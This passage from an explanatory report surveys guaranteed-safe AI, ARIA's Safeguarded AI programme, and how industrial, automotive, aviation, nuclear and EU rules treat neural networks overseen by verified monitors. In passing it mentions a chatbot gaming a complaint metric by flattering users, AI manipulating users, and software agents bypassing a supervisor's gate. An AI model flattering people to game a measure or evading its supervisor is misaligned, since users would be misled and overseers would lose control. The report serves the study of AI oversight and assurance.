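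Engineers already do this when they prove that a braking rule is safe on every road from dry to icy, and the drawback is the same. Ammann suggests showing that a virus can't infect people by checking each of its proteins against each protein on the surface of human cells. She accepts that this test would also rule out some useful gene therapies. The range of possible human behaviour may be so wide that almost no action would pass a similar test. One reader asked Ammann how anyone could build a sound model of human psychology, which would be needed to prove that an AI system won't manipulate its users.

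Dalrymple and colleagues also argue that if AI systems can carry out complicated plans reliably enough to threaten humanity, sufficiently accurate world models must be possible. This doesn't quite follow, because an AI system could succeed with a model that no person can read and that is sometimes wrong, whereas a safety proof needs a model that people can audit and that also covers rare cases.

Learning the model from data would save work, but Wang and colleagues point out that planning tends to favour actions whose results the model predicts too optimistically. A model that is right 99.9 per cent of the time may therefore be wrong much more often about the actions a planner selects. *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* (2026) proposes learned models with a measurable error, which a verifier could take into account. Researchers have built parts of such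 a system, but the complete system is still a research programme. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) lists world models with formal guarantees among its priorities and describes them as challenging to construct.

### Can anyone specify harm?

Suppose a chatbot must never give harmful advice. Whether advice is harmful depends on many facts about the person and the world, and people disagree about what counts as harm. Developers could use a measurable substitute, such as the number of complaints, but Dalrymple and colleagues warn that such substitutes often fail once a capable system optimises for them. For example, a chatbot might reduce complaints by flattering its users.

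Their main reply is to specify something narrower. A DNA synthesiser could refuse any sequence that is not on a list approved by a biosafety board, and a program can check this without a definition of harm. Dalrymple and colleagues also point out that engineers can define a collision for a whole car even though they can't define a pedestrian in pixels. This definition helps with the proof, but the car still has to detect the pedestrian.

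Ammann concedes that the approach is not promising for chatbots. It suits areas with well-understood science, such as electricity grids and supply chains. A critic who attended the workshop where the researchers drafted the paper objects that advocates mean these closed domains when they discuss feasibility, but advanced AI in general when they argue that guarantees are necessary. The objection is serious because much of what people use language models for lies outside those domains. Ammann answers that many narrow applications could together cover a wide range of uses, and that securing infrastructure would limit the damage from AI systems without guarantees.

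The guarantee depends on the world model, and a monitor can detect that the model no longer fits, as when a dry road turns wet. Monitoring a system in operation is therefore useful even if the guarantee is real, though the same critic says it would then be pointless. The proposal also does not require a failure rate of zero. Martinez Suñe, who now works on the British programme to develop these ideas, notes that a specification can set a limit on the probability of harm.

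### The UK's Safeguarded AI programme

Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) has put £59 million into this approach through its Safeguarded AI programme, which runs from 2024 to late 2027. The original aim was to show that advanced AI could work under mathematical guarantees in physical industries, and so build support for gatekeepers. The University of Oxford's *Oxford researchers awarded ARIA funding to develop safety-first AI* (2025) describes nine teams funded to develop quantitative guarantees.

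The plan has since changed considerably. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), David Dalrymple, then the programme's director, explained that he had stopped a competition to build specialised AI for the work because he expected general models to acquire most of the necessary abilities anyway. ARIA moved the £18 million into tools for writing and checking proofs.

ARIA later cancelled a second round of projects on physical systems and turned to cybersecurity. According to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI*, rapid progress had disproved the hypothesis that high-risk AI might not become openly available. Ammann, the new director, adds in her revised plan of May 2026, also titled *Safeguarded AI*, that early international agreement on gatekeepers has become less likely. These reasons concern timing and politics and don't show that the method fails, but the cancellation delays the demonstration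 on physical systems that would best answer the critics. The existing projects on physical systems will run to completion, and Ammann still hopes to certify a main controller, monitor and backup controller together.

ARIA is funding eight cybersecurity projects with £22 million. They range from containing AI agents to protecting code on millions of Android devices. Cost has been the main obstacle to such work. In *From Patching Bugs to Proving Them Gone*, Ammann writes that verifying seL4, a small operating-system core, took about 27 person-years for 9,300 lines of code. AI has made proofs much cheaper. On a 2025 benchmark of more than 12,000 tasks, general-purpose models wrote verified code for 82 per cent of tasks in one proof language, 44 per cent in another and 27 per cent in a third.

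Software also avoids part of the modelling problem, because the rules of a programming language predict exactly what a program will do on a working computer. Some specifications are also short, such as the requirement that decompressing a compressed file always returns the original. A team used AI to rewrite the widely used compression library zlib and prove that the new version meets this requirement.

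Proofs of this kind could strengthen a supervisor for software agents. A verified operating system could prevent an agent from changing the gate's settings or reaching the files by another route, which would make the assumption of sole access valid again. Somebody would still have to put into the specification that the folder called "active" holds the only restore points in use.

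## What do standards and laws require?

A factory's safety assessor, a vehicle approval authority or an aviation regulator usually has to accept the designers' evidence that a supervisor is good enough. Each works from different documents. Many of these are voluntary standards, which become binding only when a law, a contract or a regulator requires them.

To compare the standards and laws, suppose a neural network steers a vehicle and sets its speed. A verified monitor with its own laser scanner brakes if the vehicle gets too close to an obstacle. The vehicle could be a driverless truck in a factory, a car on a public road or an aircraft taxiing to a runway.

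### Factories

The tables of software techniques in IEC 61508, still in its 2010 edition, mention AI only as a way of correcting faults, and mark this as "not recommended" from safety integrity level 2 upwards. The standard is much more accommodating if the network stays outside the safety function. A control system then does not have to meet the standard itself, on four conditions:

- It is separate from and independent of the safety system.
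- The developers have considered all its reasonably foreseeable dangerous failures.
- Operating experience, analysis or industry data support the failure rate they claim for it.
- They claim no better than one dangerous failure in 100,000 hours.

If the factory tolerates one collision in 10 million hours and the network makes a dangerous error once in 100,000 hours, the monitor can fail on at most one demand in 100. To support that error rate for the network by testing alone, the developers would need about 300,000 hours without a dangerous error, which 100 trucks could complete in about four months of continuous driving.

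A network that errs once in 1,000 hours would make about nine demands a year on the monitor, too many for the per-demand measure. In the usual calculation for such cases, the monitor's own rate of dangerous failures has to meet the target of one in 10 million hours, and the network's record does not count toward it.

ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems* (2024), also known as TR 5469, covers AI more directly, but as a technical report it offers guidance, not requirements. It grades uses of AI by their influence on safety. The truck's network belongs in level C because it is outside the safety function but affects how often the monitor has to act. If the monitor itself used a network to recognise people and decide when to brake, that network would be in level A1, the most demanding. The report also grades AI technology by whether engineers can verify it with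 existing safety standards, need additional methods, or have no known way to verify it.

A successor, TS 22440, is meant to add requirements. ISO/IEC's *New Work Item Proposal* for the guidance volume of TS 22440 still allows a conventional safety function to protect an AI system. The volume of examples was still a committee draft when comments closed in April 2026, according to ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems*.

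### Cars

ISO 26262, the car industry's standard for malfunctions in electronic systems, grades safety requirements from A to D, with D the strictest. Developers may divide a D requirement between two sufficiently independent parts, such as a network and its monitor. In one permitted division, the monitor meets D and the network needs only ordinary quality management, which is below grade A. The monitor must then satisfy the whole requirement on its own, and the developers must show that the failure of a shared part, such as a power supply, could not disable both. Developers could instead assign grade B to both parts, which would allow a weaker monitor but hold the network to a stricter standard.

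The monitor also has to act in time. If a steering fault would carry the car into the next lane in half a second, and the monitor takes 0.2 seconds to detect it, the correction has to work within the remaining 0.3 seconds.

For a D requirement, the standard's target is less than one dangerous random hardware failure in 100 million hours, and safety mechanisms have to cover at least 99 per cent of the relevant single faults. These are hardware faults, so a monitor could reach 99 per cent and still miss many of the network's dangerous errors.

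ISO 21448, the standard on "safety of the intended functionality", requires developers to look for conditions that trigger dangerous behaviour, such as fog or low sun, and to show that the remaining risk is acceptable. They also have to search for dangerous situations they did not foresee. The monitor's D rating does not protect against fog that hides an obstacle from both the camera and the laser scanner.

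ISO/PAS 8800, published in 2024, adapts two road-vehicle safety standards, ISO 26262 and ISO 21448, to AI. Developers derive the neural network's safety requirements from the vehicle's, justify their choice of training data and watch for problems after release. They can rely on a monitor or a redundant sensor for part of the system's safety, but they must also justify the safety of the network itself.

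UL 4600, an American standard for vehicles without a human driver, requires a safety case and an independent assessment of it. The case has to cover faults, degraded operation and the fallback. The standard sets no pass mark for safety, so two developers could both conform while using very different fallbacks.

### Rules for fallback manoeuvres

In June 2026 the UN's forum for vehicle regulations approved two texts on automated driving. One is a Global Technical Regulation, which countries put into their own law. NHTSA's *Notice and Request for Comment* (2026) explains that a country may adopt all or part of it, or give written notice that it can't. The other, UN Regulation No. 185, would let manufacturers use an approval from one country in others. On 30 July the United Nations (2026) gave the participating countries notice that they have six months to object. Unless more than a fifth of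 them do, the regulation will take effect at the end of January 2027.

Japan's representative told the forum that the texts rely more on safety management, a safety case and in-service monitoring than on pass/fail tests (GlobalAutoRegs, *Information on the amendments introduced in the draft*, 2026). Manufacturers must show that the system is at least as safe as a competent and careful human driver (Gardner, *UN automated driving regulation*, 2026).

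Alliance for Automotive Innovation's *Comments re* (2026), a letter from the American car industry, supports the global text but objects that it gives no way to measure such a driver. American manufacturers certify their own vehicles against federal standards, which by law must be objective. The Alliance argues that rules about a company's internal processes don't set a minimum level of safety. This criticism is fair, but the measurable tests it would prefer, covering a range of scenarios, don't exist yet either.

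The Alliance also objects to a clause that would keep a vehicle stationary after a collision until a "road safety agent" directs it to move, because help may take a long time to arrive in many parts of the United States. The clause would have prevented the dragging in the Cruise case, but it would also leave some roads blocked after minor collisions.

The UN texts call the stopped state a "mitigated risk condition". According to draft guidance described in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document*, the rules determine when a vehicle must reach this condition, but not how. The vehicle should come to a full stop with its parking brake on. It could stop in its lane, on the shoulder, after leaving the motorway or in the nearest parking space.

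This leaves room for the ambiguity that the Stanford Center for Internet and Society (2022) found in the older term "minimal risk condition". The term could mean the best state that the automated system can reach, or the best state that the vehicle could reach if the automated system had no limits of its own. Suppose a car's software can't change lanes, so the car stops in the fast lane. It meets the first definition because the software could do no better, but fails the second because the steering and brakes could have taken it to the shoulder. Under the first definition, a developer could therefore comply more easily by building a less capable fallback.

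Manufacturers must report a vehicle that fails to reach the stopped state when it should. But SAE, the engineering association that defines the levels of driving automation, pointed out in April 2026 that they need not report one that stops in an unsafe place, since the rules don't define such a place. This item alone would therefore not require a report if a hundred robotaxis stopped on elevated roads. Manufacturers also need not report conflicts with other traffic on the way to the stop, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026).

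How to test the fallback is also left open. The European Commission proposed guidance that would have manufacturers explain which test scenarios they chose and how many, and it removed references to statistical methods for choosing a sample size (GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation* (2026)).

China's rules are more specific. Its first mandatory standard for level 3 and level 4 vehicles, GB 44721-2026, applies to new types from 1 July 2027 and to all types a year later. According to GlobalAutoRegs, the fallback in a level 3 car must be able to change lanes and must try to reach the roadside. The car may stop in its lane only if a severe failure makes the roadside unsafe, and the system can't start again until someone restarts the vehicle. A level 4 car must stop in a safe area, at the roadside or in its lane, depending on how severe the failure is. A car that stopped in a live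 lane only because it lost its data connection would probably not comply.

China also keeps physical tests. IGARR's *China* (2026), which describes the March version, lists conformity tests alongside an assessment of the safety case. At a UN meeting, China's representative said the national rules build on the global draft but are more detailed (GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems*, 2026).

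The EU has approval rules for fully automated vehicles, which it amended in March 2026. The original text of the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022) gives an indicative limit of one death per 10 million hours of operation, though the regulation lets manufacturers propose other measures. By the rule from the reliability section, a manufacturer would need 30 million hours without a death to support that limit statistically. Waymo's 270 million driverless miles amount to about 11 million hours at an average of 25 miles per hour.

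None of these authorities would accept the braking monitor alone as sufficient for the car in the example. The monitor prevents collisions with obstacles, but the manufacturer also has to show that the car obeys traffic rules, notices when it is leaving its operating domain and finds a suitable place to stop. Most of that evidence concerns the network, and each retrained version needs new validation and assessment.

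### Aircraft

Aviation grades development work from level A, for functions whose failure could be catastrophic, down to level E. Under ARP4754, the industry's guideline for developing aircraft systems, two independent parts can share responsibility for preventing a catastrophe, so a monitor lowers the level that the network must meet. If the monitor meets level A, the network still has to meet at least level C.

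Level C is a serious obstacle. It includes 62 of the 71 objectives that the software standard DO-178C sets for level A. One of them is tracing the source code to detailed requirements, which engineers can't do in any useful way for a neural network. The taxiing aircraft would therefore fail to meet level C because of its network, however good its monitor is.

ASTM's *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Behavior of Aircraft Systems* (2021), known as F3269, is written specifically for runtime assurance and allows the use of a function that was not developed to aerospace standards. An earlier version covered only unmanned aircraft, as the title quoted by Nagarajan, Kannan and colleagues shows; the current title refers to aircraft systems in general. The architecture surrounds the unverified function with the usual monitor, switch and backup controllers (the standard calls these controllers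 "recovery functions"). It adds an input manager, which checks the data the other parts rely on.

Developers must determine the safe boundaries and which kinds of unsafe behaviour the arrangement covers. According to ASTM, the surrounding parts must meet the assurance level set in the aircraft's safety assessment. In the example, the scanner's data checks, the monitor, the switch and the brake control might all need level A, while the network would need no assurance level.

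ASTM describes runtime assurance as an alternative to design-time assurance, which is the closest any of these standards comes to accepting a supervisor as sufficient. But F3269 is voluntary, and the aviation authority decides whether it is enough for a particular aircraft. An authority might accept it for a small drone over fields but still require evidence about the network in an airliner, where needless interventions can themselves be dangerous.

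The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) gives a monitor less credit. Its guidance on machine learning, the *Concept Paper*, sets objectives for the training data, the learning process and how well people can understand the results. If a developer can only partly meet some of these objectives, a monitor with a conventional backup can make up for the remaining risk, but it can't replace the initial safety and security analysis. The taxiing network would therefore need a documented operating domain, suitable data and tests of how well it generalises, even with a level A monitor beside it.

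The guidance is not binding, but EASA is turning it into rules. EASA says its first proposal contains detailed specifications for trustworthy AI in response to the EU AI Act. According to Unmanned Airspace's *EASA opens consultation on AI in aviation*, the proposal covers AI that assists people or works in a team with them, and leaves reinforcement learning and generative AI for later. Many of the controllers that researchers put behind safety filters use reinforcement learning, so the proposal does not yet cover them.

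The main industry standard for certifying machine learning in aircraft is also unfinished. SAE and its European counterpart, EUROCAE, are writing it jointly as ARP6983 and ED-324. In August 2025, they aimed to publish it in June 2026 (SAE International and EUROCAE, 2025). EUROCAE's *WG-114* now lists it as a draft with a target date of 31 December 2026, and a companion report on reinforcement learning is due in mid-2027.

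The FAA's 2024 roadmap for AI safety assurance sets out plans but does not give developers a method for getting a system certified. It distinguishes AI that stops learning before it enters service from AI that keeps learning afterward, and recommends starting with uses where a failure would do little harm. The taxiing network is the first kind, which is easier to assess because the aircraft runs the same version that engineers tested.

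### Nuclear plants

Nuclear regulators have long dealt with complicated control systems that run alongside simple protection systems, and they rely mostly on the protection system and its independence for safety. IEEE 603, the American standard for reactor safety systems, includes a rule that would be useful for any supervisor. If a single event, such as a faulty sensor, could both make the control system create a dangerous condition and stop the protection channels from responding, the designer must provide other protection that the event can't affect. If the network and the monitor in the vehicle example shared one laser scanner, the design would break this rule.

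In 2024 the nuclear regulators of Britain, Canada and the United States issued joint advice on AI. They said it is hard to quantify how often an AI component will fail, and advised developers to design the surrounding system to stay safe when one does. They did not rule out AI, but a neural network that helps to run a plant is much easier to justify than one inside the shutdown system.

For software in a safety system, British regulators also look for evidence of high-quality work at every stage of production and for independent checks of the finished product, which are needed even if the development record is clean. Developers could provide both for a verified monitor of a few hundred lines of code, but would struggle to provide either for a neural network.

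### The EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act applies to many industries, but an amending law has delayed its duties for high-risk systems. The amendment has been in force since 27 July 2026, according to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus delays key deadlines, introduces new rules*. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* gives the new start dates as 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems in listed fields and 2 August 2028 for AI built into products such as lifts. The listed fields include safety components in electricity and water supply. Cars and aircraft fall mainly under their own sectors' laws, which must take the Act's requirements into account, and the amendment has special provisions for machinery, as SRD Rechtsanwälte's *Digital Omnibus AI* (2026) notes.

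Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires that people can oversee a high-risk system effectively. Where appropriate and proportionate, they must be able to intervene or press a stop button that lets the system "come to a halt in a safe state". An automatic monitor does not meet this requirement, because the overseer must be a person. Even with a verified monitor, a neural network that runs part of a power grid would still need operators who understand the system's limits and can take over. The system also needs a safe state to halt in, so the developer of a grid controller has to design one, for example by handing the grid back to conventional software.

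Article 15 of the EU AI Act requires appropriate accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. Developers may achieve robustness through redundancy, "which may include backup or fail-safe plans". The Act therefore permits a backup controller but does not require one, and it sets no maximum failure rate. A monitor also counts under Article 9 as a way to control risks that the developer can't remove by design. Even with a monitor, the network needs suitable training data, technical documentation, automatic logs and a declared level of accuracy.

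An effective monitor might take a network out of the high-risk category. The 2024 text of the EU AI Act defines a safety component partly by whether its failure would endanger people or property, and a developer could argue that a monitored network's failure would not. The developer would have to show that the monitor's coverage is sufficient for that particular network, and it is unclear whether an authority would accept the argument.

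### Proofs, probabilities and procedures

None of these regimes insists on a mathematical theorem about the supervised system. They mostly require a prescribed process, with probability bounds for hardware.

| Regime | Mathematical proof | Probability bound | Prescribed process |
|---|---|---|---|
| IEC 61508 | Recommended for software at higher levels | Required for random hardware failures | Required |
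| ISO 26262 | Recommended for software at higher grades | Required for hardware at higher grades | Required |
| UN rules on automated driving | Not required | No fixed figure | Required, with a safety case |
| Aircraft certification | May replace some software tests | Required for equipment failures | Required |
| British nuclear regulation | Can serve as an independent check | Expected, with a limit on claims for software | Required |
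| EU AI Act | Not required | Accuracy declared, but no set threshold | Required |

A proof of the braking rule would count under several of these regimes as evidence about the monitor's software, but not about the scanner or the brakes. The proof fits most naturally under ASTM F3269, which requires a developer to justify the safe boundaries. The developer can do this by proving that the backup controller will keep the vehicle inside them.

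Standards could in principle set probability bounds for the network as well. IEC 61508 comes closest to doing so, because it gives limited credit for the measured failure rate of an unverified control system. ISO 26262 has no equivalent. If the monitor carries the whole ASIL D requirement, ISO 26262 treats a network that errs every day the same as one that errs once a decade, although the monitor has to catch the first network's errors thousands of times as often.
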